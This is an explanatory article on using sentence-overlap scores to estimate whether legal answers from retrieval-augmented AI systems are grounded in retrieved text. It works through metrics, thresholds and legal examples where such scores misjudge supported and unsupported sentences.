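# Sentence overlap as a measure of groundedness in legal answers built on retrieved text

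## What it means for a legal answer to be grounded

Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which a machine-written legal answer is supported by the texts the system retrieved before writing it. A statement of law is of little use without an authority that the reader can check, and language models write fluent statements of law whether or not one exists. Sentence overlap is a way to estimate groundedness that takes little computation. A program compares each sentence of the answer with the retrieved texts and reports the share of sentences whose wording matches closely enough.

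### From question to answer

Most of these systems work by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The developer first cuts a collection of statutes, judgments or guidance into passages short enough to search and to fit into a model's input. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) cuts a criminal-law manual from the Judicial College of Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

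For each question, the system searches the collection and keeps the few highest-scoring passages. Some systems search by keyword. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system then adds the chosen passages to the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer, usually with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. A model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* can consult the retrieved case record instead of relying only on what it retained from training, which may be very little for an obscure case.

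The search step is harder in law than in most fields, because two texts can closely resemble each other and have no legal bearing on each other. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, a benchmark of Canadian case law, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) gave several systems a question from someone whose former partner kept entering the house uninvited, even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems returned a judgment about police officers entering a suspect's trailer during a murder investigation. Both situations involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the judgment it is the police who enter, and the legal issue is different.

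Nothing in the writing step forces the model to use the retrieved passages. It may draw on its training instead, or add a plausible qualification that no passage contains. So a bad answer can come from a bad search, from the model departing from the passages, or from both.

### Grounded answers can be wrong, and correct answers ungrounded

Correctness is whether the answer states the applicable law accurately, whatever the system retrieved. Correctness and groundedness often coincide, but an answer can have either one without the other, or neither. For example, a user might ask which test US federal courts apply to a state's abortion restrictions. Until 2022, the correct answer was the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* that year in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the test is now rational-basis review, which is much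 easier for a state to satisfy.

| Retrieved passage | Answer | Grounded? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holding in *Dobbs* | Rational-basis review | Yes | Yes |
| An older opinion applying *Casey* | The undue-burden test | Yes | No |
| An older opinion applying *Casey* | Rational-basis review | No | Yes |
| The holding in *Dobbs* | Strict scrutiny | No | No |

The second row resembles an error that Magesh and colleagues found when they tested LexisNexis's research tool. The tool gave the undue-burden test as current law and linked to a real case that no court had overturned. That case described *Casey*, and the tool's answer followed the description. In the third row, the model's knowledge of *Dobbs* presumably came from its training. The answer is right, but the user can't confirm it from the material supplied.

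How often do the two properties separate? Butler and Butler scored them independently on 100 expert-written questions, with a language model as the grader. An answer counted as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, relevant or not, and as correct if it entailed an expert's reference answer. With one search model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was grounded on 95% of questions and correct on 95%. With a weaker one, which found the annotated passage only 52% of the time instead of 86%, groundedness was 96% and correctness fell to 77%. Anyone watching groundedness alone would have seen a gain of one point. The pattern is less clean for the other language model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose groundedness dropped from 97% to 87% under the same swap, apparently because it invents more when the passages don't help. (The better search model is a product of Isaacus, the company behind the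 benchmark, though that has little bearing on the point here.)

People who build these tests disagree a little about whether faithfulness or correctness should come first. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) label the two separately, then rank pairs of answers by faithfulness first. When the passages contain the answer, a faithful wrong response therefore ranks above an unfaithful right one. Butler and Butler defend a similar ordering, arguing that a reader can always disprove a false conclusion that comes with its evidence but can never prove a true one that comes without it. That is an overstatement, because a lawyer can look the point up elsewhere, but the lawyer is then doing the research from scratch and the tool has saved no time.

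### Two senses of "grounded"

So far "grounded" has been used in its computer-science sense, meaning that the answer follows the passages supplied. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024), from the research arm of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, likewise defines it as support from "the provided legal source material". This definition does not cover whether the search supplied the right material.

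Lawyers usually mean more than that when they call a proposition well grounded. Magesh and colleagues adopt the legal sense because they want to judge the search and the writing together. In this sense, an answer is grounded if its key propositions make valid references to legal documents that govern the question. They use three labels and illustrate each with a correct "yes" to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

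- With a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right, the answer is **grounded**.
- With a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police interrogation, it is **misgrounded**: there is a citation, but the source does not support the claim or does not apply.
- With no citation, it is **ungrounded**.

The two definitions of "grounded" conflict in two cases. An answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is grounded to a computer scientist but misgrounded to Magesh and colleagues. An answer that copies a retrieved statute word for word but omits the citation is ungrounded under their scheme, but clearly grounded to a computer scientist. Groundedness figures from the two traditions should therefore never be reported in the same column.

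Later work has extended the legal sense of groundedness. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes reliability depend on the standing of the source and on whether an authority licenses the proposition for the relevant jurisdiction, date, forum and procedural stage. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers residential leases, marks down an answer that reaches the expected conclusion by applying rules for a different kind of tenancy.

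There is evidence that, even without retrieval, language models do not always get the conclusion and the authority right together. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a known answer and governing provision. The prompts asked for reasoning and did not mention citations, but the models cited statutes anyway. On the criminal-law questions, between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses, depending on the model, chose the right answer without citing the governing provision, and between 15.2% and 21.7% cited the provision but chose the wrong answer. Multiple choice probably inflates the first figure, because a model can eliminate options without finding the rule, and some of those responses cited nothing at all. The second figure is stronger evidence, because in those responses the models cited the right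 provision and still misapplied it.

### What the commercial tools got wrong in 2024

The distinction between the senses mattered commercially. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, taking 40 word for word from existing question sets and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before running the study so that they could not select the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar-exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would reject.

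Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. Legally trained readers scored every answer by hand. A fourth reader, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict 85.4% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, which corrects for agreement by chance).

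An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. By that definition, the three legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Some of these errors would pass a check for fabricated cases. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. The citation was hallucination-free only in the narrow sense that its link led to a real case.

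The rates need careful reading because a single false statement made a whole answer count as hallucinated. Westlaw's tool, which had the highest rate, also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down partly by declining to answer or giving no citation on more than 60% of the questions. These products are now old, but *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight research-built systems and found that the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim still ranged from 8% to nearly half, depending on the system.

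### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Language researchers usually define "support" using three labels for the relation between a text and a statement. The text *entails* the statement if the statement must be true when the text is true, and *contradicts* it if the statement must then be false. If the text leaves the matter open, the relation is *neutral*. Suppose the retrieved passage is this invented provision: "The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends."

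| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the passage | Words also in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "A landlord has no more than two weeks to give back the deposit once a tenancy is over." | Entailment | 4 of 18 |
| "The landlord need not return the deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends." | Contradiction | 12 of 14 |
| "The landlord must return the deposit with interest within 14 days after the tenancy ends." | Neutral | 13 of 15 |

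Only the first sentence is grounded. The neutral one may well be good law, if some other section provides for interest, but this passage doesn't establish it. A contradicted sentence is generally the more serious failure, because the system had retrieved the rule and stated its opposite.

The same relation can also test correctness if an expert's answer replaces the retrieved passages, as in Butler and Butler's benchmark. Expert answers are expensive, and nobody has written one for most questions that real users ask. The retrieved passages are always available, which is a large part of why groundedness is measured much more often than correctness.

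### Why anyone wants an automatic score

A competent lawyer with the passages and the answer side by side can apply these labels. Magesh and colleagues thought their study required that level of review, which they called "expensive and time-consuming". Zhao and colleagues' annotators, mostly law students, needed two to three hours to research and answer a batch of eight questions, or roughly 15 to 23 minutes each. The team expected checking what the machines had retrieved to be faster, but it took over an hour per question on average, and they had the resources to do it for only 30 of their 532 questions. Data collection and manual evaluation together cost about 6,000 Canadian dollars.

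Having a lawyer read the answers is tolerable for a study done once, but impractical for a developer who wants to know whether last night's change to the search made the answers worse. It is even less practical in a live product, where each answer may need to be sent for review or rewritten before the user sees it. Trautmann and colleagues timed their methods with live use in mind. A language model can read the answers instead, but it adds cost and delay to each one. Comparing words needs no language model, takes almost no time, and gives the same number whoever reruns it.

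It is unclear how well shared wording indicates support. The deposit example was designed to make word-matching perform badly, so the one supported sentence shares the fewest words with the provision. In real answers, shared wording and support often go together, because a model with a statute in its prompt tends to reuse the statute's language. But Trautmann and colleagues give a pair of answers, on when a party's duty to preserve documents ends, that differ only in their last few words. The first says the duty lapses when the party no longer reasonably expects litigation, which the source passages support. The second, written by a language model instructed to alter the first subtly, says the duty lapses when the party files a motion to dismiss, which the passages do not support. Nearly every word that a matching program would count is the same in both.

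## How the sentence-overlap score is computed

To compute the score, a program needs the answer, the retrieved passages and a rule for comparing them. It then takes these steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Normalise both texts, for example by putting them in lower case and stripping punctuation.
3. Compare each answer sentence with every passage and measure the shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1.
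4. Keep the highest value for each sentence.
5. Pass the sentence if that value reaches a threshold.
6. Report the share of sentences that passed.

As a formula:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1{ maxⱼ o(sᵢ, pⱼ) ≥ t }

Here s₁ to sₙ are the answer's sentences, each pⱼ is a passage, o is the overlap measure and t is the threshold. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

The score has no single standard version. The outer part of the formula is fairly common. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024), for instance, also defines groundedness as the fraction of sentences that the retrieved documents ground. But developers choose o, t, and the rules for splitting and normalising, so two teams can both report 0.75 and have measured quite different things.

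### A worked example

Take this invented passage:

> A tenant may end a periodic tenancy by giving the landlord written notice at least 30 days before the end of the rental period. The notice is void if the tenant does not sign it.

A system retrieves it and writes four sentences:

1. "A tenant may end a periodic tenancy by giving the landlord written notice."
2. "The tenant gives the landlord written notice at least 60 days before the end of the rental period."
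3. "An unsigned letter ending the lease has no legal effect."
4. "The notice is void if the tenant does sign it."

The passage supports only sentences 1 and 3. Sentence 1 leaves out the 30 days, but the passage supports what the sentence does state. Sentence 2 gives the wrong deadline, and sentence 4 reverses the rule by dropping "not". The true share of supported sentences is 0.50.

The simplest overlap measure is word containment, which is the number of words in the answer sentence that also occur in the passage, divided by the number of words in the sentence. Sentence 2 has 18 words, and the passage contains all of them except "gives" and "60", so its containment is 16/18, or 0.89. Sentence 3 has ten words and shares only one of them, "the", with the passage, so its containment is 0.10. Sentences 1 and 4 both score 1.00.

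At a threshold of 0.7, sentences 1, 2 and 4 pass and the answer scores 0.75. The check classifies only sentence 1 correctly. Sentences 2 and 4 are false acceptances (unsupported sentences counted as grounded), and sentence 3 is a false rejection (a supported sentence counted as ungrounded).

Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the check reject sentence 2 and lowers the score to 0.50, which equals the true share. However, the check still rejects sentence 3, which is supported, and accepts sentence 4, which is false. These two errors cancel in the total, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the check had worked. No threshold would sort all four sentences correctly, because sentence 3 has the lowest containment and sentence 4 ties for the highest.

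### Ways to measure shared wording

**Word containment** ignores word order. Its value falls when the answer adds a word but not when the answer drops one, so the missing "not" in sentence 4 does not lower it.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) applies containment to whole answers. Its systems research the same question on the web several times, then vote on the answer, giving more weight to answers whose wording closely matches a retrieved document. The paper divides the overlap by the words of the answer alone. The main alternative, the Jaccard index, divides by the combined vocabulary of answer and document, which penalises an answer for relying on a long document. Judgments and statutes are long, so the same reasoning applies to legal answers. The paper also counts each distinct word only once. Under that rule, sentence 2 scores 13/15, or 0.87, because the repeated "the"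 no longer raises its score.

**Word n-gram coverage** compares runs of n consecutive words, so it is sensitive to word order. In *EvidenT*, a paper on a question-answering assistant at Bloomberg, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide the number of runs that the answer and document share by the number of runs in the answer. Longer runs make the test stricter. When they simply prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer with citations, the cited documents contained on average 89% of the answers' words, but only 64% of the two-word runs, 44% of the five-word runs and 32% of the ten-word runs.

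Even for a fixed n, there are two ways to count coverage. Sentence 2 contains 14 five-word runs, and six of them appear in the passage, so its coverage by Kabra and colleagues' formula is 0.43. Counting the words that lie inside at least one shared run instead gives 14 of the 18 words, or 0.78. The gap is large because one changed word can break up to five runs, and "60" alone breaks five of the 14. Both figures could reasonably be called "five-word coverage", so anyone who uses the term needs to say which one they mean.

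**Character n-gram overlap** applies the same idea to runs of characters, including spaces. In *According to* (2023), Weller and colleagues introduced a version called QUIP-Score (Quoted Information Precision) to measure how much of a model's output repeats its training data. QUIP-Score is the share of the output's character runs that also occur in the reference text. It uses characters because models split text into tokens differently. The original run length is 25 characters, or roughly four or five English words, and *Verifiable by Design* (2024) keeps it. Trautmann and colleagues adapted the measure to legal answers by comparing them with retrieved text instead of training data, and settled on runs of 21 characters.

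**F1 overlap** is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the passage and the share of the passage's words that appear in the answer. This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. *Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure how far a model relies on a retrieved passage. When single sentences are scored, a short one gets a low score against a long passage because it can't contain much of the passage. Sentence 1 copies the passage exactly but scores only 0.54, while Sentence 2 gives the wrong deadline and scores 0.60 because it is longer.

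**Exact substring match** is the strictest measure. A sentence scores 1 if the passage contains it character for character and 0 otherwise. Sentence 1 matches only if the program strips punctuation first, because it ends with a full stop after "notice", where the sentence in the passage continues.

The table applies these measures to the tenancy answer, in lower case and without punctuation, with a threshold of 0.7 throughout.

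| Overlap measure | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word containment | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Words inside shared five-word runs | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share of five-word runs | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Share of 21-character runs | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| F1 with the whole passage | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0 |
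| Exact substring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The same answer and passage therefore produce scores from 0 to 0.75, depending on the version used. The character version matches the true share, but again only because it wrongly accepts sentence 4 and wrongly rejects sentence 3. Exact matching and the share of five-word runs get the most verdicts right, three of four each, but only because this answer contains just one supported paraphrase, which both reject.

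Exact matching makes more sense for text in quotation marks, which is supposed to reproduce the source's words. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had a small model extract facts from accident reports and quote its evidence. Depending on how they chose the examples in the prompt, 54% or 59% of the quotations appeared verbatim in the report. They note that a verbatim quotation may still fail to support the fact attached to it. Legal quotations need extra handling because lawyers routinely shorten them with ellipses and mark small changes in brackets, both of which break an exact match.

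### Giving rare words more weight

All of these measures count "the" as much as "60". This is often corrected by weighting each word by its inverse document frequency, the logarithm of the number of passages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Containment is then the total weight of the shared words divided by the total weight of the sentence. If "60" weighed as much as five ordinary words, the containment of sentence 2 would fall from 16/18 to 16/22, or 0.73. Sentence 4 would stay at 1.00 under any weights, because the passage contains all of its words.

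Kook and colleagues have evidence that containment distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones mainly through rare words. Containment was higher in correct answers by 0.145 for words containing digits, such as years and codes, and by 0.092 for capitalised names, but by only 0.010 for common content words. Their questions were general web research, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to law. The ordering probably does, because legal answers often depend on a section number, a deadline or a sum of money.

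A cruder method deletes common words. Paranjape and colleagues do this in their Novel-F1 measure, which also ignores words already in the user's input. They had noticed that even with the right passage removed, their models got an F1 of about 15 out of 100 against a human-written reply, while the best models reached only about 19. Deleting common words lowered the 15 to 8, and also ignoring the input's words lowered it to 4, so most of the overlap had come from words that any reply on the subject would use.

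Their lists of common words would cause problems in law, however. The list for web-search questions has 55 entries, including "not", "no", "or", "between", "should" and "days". Deleting them makes a rule and its negation identical. Ignoring words that appear in the question also causes problems. If a tenant asks, "Is 60 days' notice enough?", the program discards the "60" in sentence 2, even though that number makes the sentence false.

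### Sentence embeddings

Some developers replace word-matching with embeddings like those used for search, computed for single sentences. The program takes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Two sentences with no words in common can score highly, so this isn't a lexical measure, but the similarity can replace o in the same formula.

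*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) finds the most similar source sentence for each answer sentence and averages the similarities, with no threshold. The average doesn't show how many answer sentences match the source poorly, because four sentences at 0.5 average the same as two at 1 and two at 0.

Trautmann and colleagues apply a threshold to embeddings from a version of the language model BERT trained on legal text. In their grounded answers, the similarity between a sentence and its closest source sentence was typically between 0.8 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject hardly any grounded sentences, and perhaps hardly any ungrounded ones either, since the ungrounded answers in their data are light edits of the grounded answers. A threshold that suits word containment can't simply be reused for embeddings.

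Does the choice of measure matter much in practice? Kook and colleagues swapped containment for Jaccard, ROUGE-style F1 (ROUGE is a family of overlap measures from research on summarisation) and two formulas from keyword search. They concluded that the choice matters only at the margin. On one benchmark, voting accuracy stayed between 69.0% and 71.7% whichever they used. With one model on another benchmark, though, it dropped from 80.6% with containment to between 70.9% and 73.8% with the others, which is more than a margin. Embeddings did slightly worse than containment in the three settings where they tried them, at about 100,000 times the computing cost. (Containment took around 0.3 milliseconds per answer.)

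Their result is not very reassuring here in any case. A vote depends only on how rival answers to the same question compare with each other, so a measure that runs 0.2 too low for every answer does little harm. A sentence-overlap score, however, compares each value with a fixed threshold, so the same error could make half the sentences fail.

### Normalisation

Normalisation can change which sentences pass. Many programs reduce words to their stems, so that "gives" and "giving" count as the same word. In the tenancy example, this raises the containment of sentence 2 from 0.89 to 0.94, above the stricter threshold of 0.9. The score at that threshold then rises from 0.50 back to 0.75, even though sentence 2 is false. Stemming also matches "ending" with "end" in sentence 3, the supported paraphrase, but its containment rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, so it still fails.

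Kook and colleagues put text in lower case, convert variant forms of the same character to one form, strip web addresses and formatting, and remove about 130 function words, but they don't use stemming. They also drop single-character tokens. Dropping these tokens is a sensible way to clean up web pages, but in a statute it deletes the 7 from "within 7 days", so an answer that gives the period as 9 days still matches perfectly.

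In character matching, a line break in the middle of a sentence, a double space or a curly apostrophe breaks every run that crosses it, unless the program standardizes these first. Such mismatches are one reason to treat QUIP-Score as a lower bound on how much a text quotes, as *According to* does.

### The threshold

A published threshold is hard to justify out of context. Kabra and colleagues found that 0.7 worked best for five-word coverage in their system, where a model copies passages from the documents and a program checks each copy against the document it names. If coverage is above 0.7, the program keeps the copy. Between 0 and 0.7, it cuts the copy down to the part that matches. At 0, it looks for another retrieved document that matches and discards the copy if it finds none. The copies were supposed to be verbatim, so low coverage was good evidence of an error. When a model words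 an answer itself, low coverage may only mean that it paraphrased, so a threshold for such answers has to come from labelled examples of the same kind.

The threshold also makes the score change in jumps, which are larger for shorter answers. The answers in Trautmann and colleagues' data average about five sentences. A five-sentence answer can score only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a single sentence whose own score rises from 0.69 to 0.70 raises the answer's score by 0.2. Averaging over hundreds of answers smooths this out, but that doesn't help with a decision about one answer, such as whether to send it to a lawyer for review.

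### Where a legal sentence begins and ends

Simple sentence splitters break the text at a full stop followed by a space and a capital letter. Legal writing has many full stops that don't end a sentence, as in "v.", "Cal. App. 4th" and "F. Supp." If sentence 1 of the tenancy answer had begun with an invented case, as in "Under Smith v. Jones, a tenant may end a periodic tenancy by giving the landlord written notice," a simple splitter would break it after "v."

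A careful splitter keeps this sentence whole. The passage contains 13 of the sentence's 17 words, so its containment is 0.76. A simple splitter cuts the sentence after "v.", leaving "Under Smith v.", which matches nothing, and the remainder, which scores 13/14, or 0.93. The answer now appears to have five sentences.

| Threshold | Score with correct splitting | Score with the false break |
|---|---|---|
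| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The same mistake lowers the score at one threshold and raises it at the other, so adding a constant to the score cannot correct for it.

Sentences can also be too long. Statutes, and answers modelled on them, often put a list of conditions into one sentence, separated by semicolons. At a containment threshold of 0.7, a 60-word sentence can include 18 words that appear nowhere in the passage and still pass, which is enough for an invented exception. Splitting at semicolons or list items gives smaller units and a stricter test, but some items will then lack the opening words needed to understand them.

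Citations can lower the score even when the text is split correctly. In the example above, the case name lowered sentence 1's score from 1.00 to 0.76, although the statement of law hadn't changed. The effect can also depend on where the system stores the citation. *A New Metadata-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Architecture for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering* (Jove-Ticona, Duarte-Coaquera and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches details such as the title "Legislative Decree No. 728" to each passage of Peruvian labour law as metadata. An overlap program that read only the passage text would count a correct reference to that decree as unsupported wording. Stripping citations before scoring seems the better default, but the citations then need a separate check for accuracy.

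Boilerplate distorts the score in both directions. Legal tools often end answers with something like "This is general information, not legal advice. Please consult a lawyer." Both sentences fail because no statute contains them. Adding them to the tenancy answer lowers its score at the 0.7 threshold from 0.75 to 0.50, even though the legal content is unchanged. A developer can exclude such sentences from the count if the rule for excluding them is fixed before anyone sees the results.

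Stock phrases in the statutes, by contrast, raise the score. "For the purposes of this section" supplies six of the 11 words in "For the purposes of this section, a lodger is a tenant." That sentence scores at least 0.55 against any passage that contains the phrase, even if the passage has nothing to do with lodgers.

### Several passages

Most systems retrieve more than one passage, so the program can compare each sentence of the answer with the best-matching passage, the best-matching sentence from any passage, or all the passages pooled into one text.

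Pooling is the most lenient method. Suppose the system had also retrieved a provision under which a landlord must give "at least 60 days" of notice. The pooled text would then contain the "60" that sentence 2 lacked, and the sentence's containment would rise from 0.89 to 0.94, even though it wrongly applies the landlord's deadline to the tenant. Each passage the system adds enlarges the pool of words, making false sentences of this kind easier to assemble from it.

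Kook and colleagues use only the best-matching document because, they argue, a pool of mostly irrelevant text can hide a strong match. In their tests, adding up to 16 irrelevant documents did not change the results. However, adding candidates can raise the maximum score but never lower it. Paranjape and colleagues had a model write a separate reply from each of five passages. The average F1 between reply and passage was 18.6 for the top-ranked passage and 26.2 when they kept the highest of the five scores. Scores from a system that retrieves three passages and one that retrieves ten are therefore not directly comparable.

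Single-source matching also penalises an answer that combines rules properly. The sentence "The tenant must give written notice at least 30 days before the end of the rental period and must sign it" draws on both sentences of the tenancy passage. Its containment is 17/21, or 0.81, against the two together, but 15/21, or 0.71, against the better-matching one alone. With a threshold of 0.8, it counts as grounded only if the developer split the statute so that both rules fell in the same passage.

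### What legal studies report

Legal studies seldom report the score in the form given at the start of this section. The closest published check, by Trautmann and colleagues, compares each answer sentence with every sentence of the retrieved text, once by 21-character overlap and once by embedding similarity. It labels the whole answer grounded or ungrounded rather than reporting a share of sentences. Trautmann and colleagues tuned the overlap length and both thresholds on a development set of 162 answers, but their paper doesn't give the thresholds or explain how the sentence values combine into the label. Another team could follow the general method but couldn't reproduce the exact check from the paper.

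*All for law and law for all* (2025), on a system for legal research, first used an overlap measure, ROUGE recall, and later dropped it. The score was the average of three versions of ROUGE recall, which count shared single words, word pairs and longer sequences. It compared the system's answers with reference answers rather than retrieved passages, so it did not measure groundedness. It was dropped partly because correct answers scored lower when their wording differed from the reference. Overlap with passages has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the model never sees the reference answer but is given the passages and tends to borrow their phrasing.

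Jove-Ticona and colleagues (August 2026) report no sentence-overlap score. Their "faithfulness" score is easy to mistake for one because it is also a fraction, the share of statements in the answer that are supported. These are short factual statements extracted from the answer, and an entailment model decides whether the passages support each one. Faithfulness in their system ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across three language models, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for a basic version. They rejected measures such as ROUGE because surface similarity fails to capture factual grounding. Their test set would have suited an overlap measure, however, because they kept a question only if its answer appeared verbatim in the source text.

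## Which legal sentences the overlap score gets wrong

Checking an answer by overlap is easy when it appears verbatim in the statute. But answers often have to simplify or translate the law, combine several provisions, or apply a rule to someone's situation. The score tends to reject such sentences even when the law supports them. It also accepts sentences that keep almost all of a statute's words but change its effect.

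Most of the examples below use section 188 of the Housing Act 1996, from *Part VII Homelessness*, which sets out what English councils owe to homeless people. Subsection (1) applies when a council has "reason to believe that an applicant may be homeless", eligible for assistance and in priority need. The council then "must secure that accommodation is available for the applicant's occupation". This duty usually ends when the council notifies the applicant of its decision. If the applicant asks for a review, under subsection (3) the council "may" secure accommodation in the meantime. Unless otherwise stated, scores measure word containment against the whole of section 188, excluding its heading.

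### Supported sentences that fail

| What the answer does | Answer sentence | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the rule in plain language | "If there is reason to think you might be homeless, entitled to help and in priority need, the council has to make sure you have somewhere to stay." | 0.57 |
| Translates the rule into Spanish | "La autoridad puede ofrecer alojamiento mientras se resuelve la revisión." | 0 |
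| Combines subsections | "For an applicant who seems to qualify, accommodation is compulsory while the council investigates but optional while it reviews a refusal." | 0.43 |
| Applies the rule to the user | "You asked for a review on Tuesday, so the council can choose whether to house you until it decides." | 0.42 |

All four fail at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.55, the plain-language sentence would pass, but so would "The council has 24 hours to find emergency accommodation for an applicant with priority need," which scores 0.67 even though section 188 sets no such deadline.

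Embeddings suit plain language better because they don't depend on shared vocabulary, but legal sentences tend to have similar embeddings. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, found that no measure it tested reliably gave unrelated sentences the lowest score, probably because the sentences shared legal vocabulary.

The larger cost is that embeddings barely react to small edits that change the law. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 such edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes in French, for example replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). For each measure, Baral took the drop in score from an identical sentence to an unrelated one and calculated how much of that drop the edit produced:

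margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

A measure that scored the edited sentence as unrelated would have a margin of 1. Word overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, had a margin of only 0.079. Four embedding models and three versions of BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare texts word by word, had even smaller margins, from 0.022 to 0.039. A developer who switches from word overlap to embeddings will therefore probably reject fewer good paraphrases, but will be even less able to detect a "may" changed to a "must".

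Lowering the threshold does not help when the answer and the law are in different languages. The Spanish sentence means "The authority may offer accommodation while the review is being decided", which is correct, but it shares no words with the Act. Multilingual embeddings can compare the two languages directly. LaBSE, a multilingual model that Baral tested, had a margin of 0.039. Baral tested it only within French, but there is little reason to expect it to separate "may" from "must" better across languages. If the law has an official text in the answer's language, as Canadian federal statutes do in English and French, comparing the answer with that text avoids the problem. Otherwise the developer can translate the answer before scoring it, but the translation may introduce an error or remove one.

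Sentences that combine provisions cause a different problem. The third sentence in the table fails even against the whole of section 188, because it summarises "must" and "may" as "compulsory" and "optional". A threshold of 0.4 would accept it, but passing the test would then show very little about groundedness. "The tenant has to pay for the repairs to the roof" scores 0.64 against section 188, entirely from words such as "the", "has" and "to".

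The provisions that an answer combines may also share little vocabulary. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, April 2026), a study of questions about South Korean fire-safety law, gives the example of someone asking how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open corridor. The answer determined whether the storey counted as "windowless", a classification that can require extra equipment such as sprinklers. One decree defined a windowless storey but left the measurement of floor area to another, which required measuring from the centrelines of the walls. The official reply drew on both decrees.

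Embeddings are a poor guide to such connections. Chae and colleagues started from the provisions a search had found and reached a needed provision at a rate of 0.156 by following citations one step, compared with 0.041 by following the closest embeddings. *All for law and law for all* reports a related problem with word overlap. As its system retrieved more passages, ROUGE recall against reference answers fell, while BERTScore and a faithfulness score held steady or improved.

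Sentences that apply the law to the user's facts score low because no statute mentions the user's review request or the day they made it. The developer could add the user's question to the text being compared. That would raise the score, but it would also count the user's mistakes as support. If the user wrongly wrote "the council must house me until the review is over", an answer that repeated this would match perfectly. Embeddings probably help less here than with paraphrase, since much of the sentence concerns facts that no passage contains. They also don't check whether the facts meet the rule's conditions.

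### Unsupported sentences that pass

Magesh and colleagues recorded two of the errors below in Westlaw's research tool. One is about the FCC, the US broadcasting regulator, and the other is about the company Linden. The example with a changed number alters the fire-safety decree that Chae and colleagues quote, and the others alter section 188.

| Error | Source | Answer | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
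| Changed number | Openings count only if "a circle with a diameter of at least 50 centimeters" can pass through them | "A circle with a diameter of at least 30 centimeters can pass through it." | 0.93 |
| Lost negation | The FCC's policy on "fleeting expletives" was not arbitrary and capricious | The policy "is arbitrary and capricious" | 1.00 |
| Dropped conditions | The applicant must appear to be homeless, eligible and in priority need | "If the authority have reason to believe that an applicant may be homeless, they must secure accommodation for the applicant." | 1.00 |
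| "May" becomes "must" | The authority "may" secure accommodation during a review | "The authority must secure accommodation for the applicant pending a decision on review." | 1.00 |
| Swapped parties | The duty ends "when the authority notify the applicant" | "The duty comes to an end when the applicant notifies the authority." | 0.92 |
| Two rules joined | The general duty requires apparent priority need; a special duty applies "regardless of whether the applicant has a priority need" | "If an applicant may be homeless, the authority must secure accommodation regardless of whether the applicant has a priority need." | 1.00 |
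| A party's position given as the holding | "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection" | "the court recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" | 0.88 |

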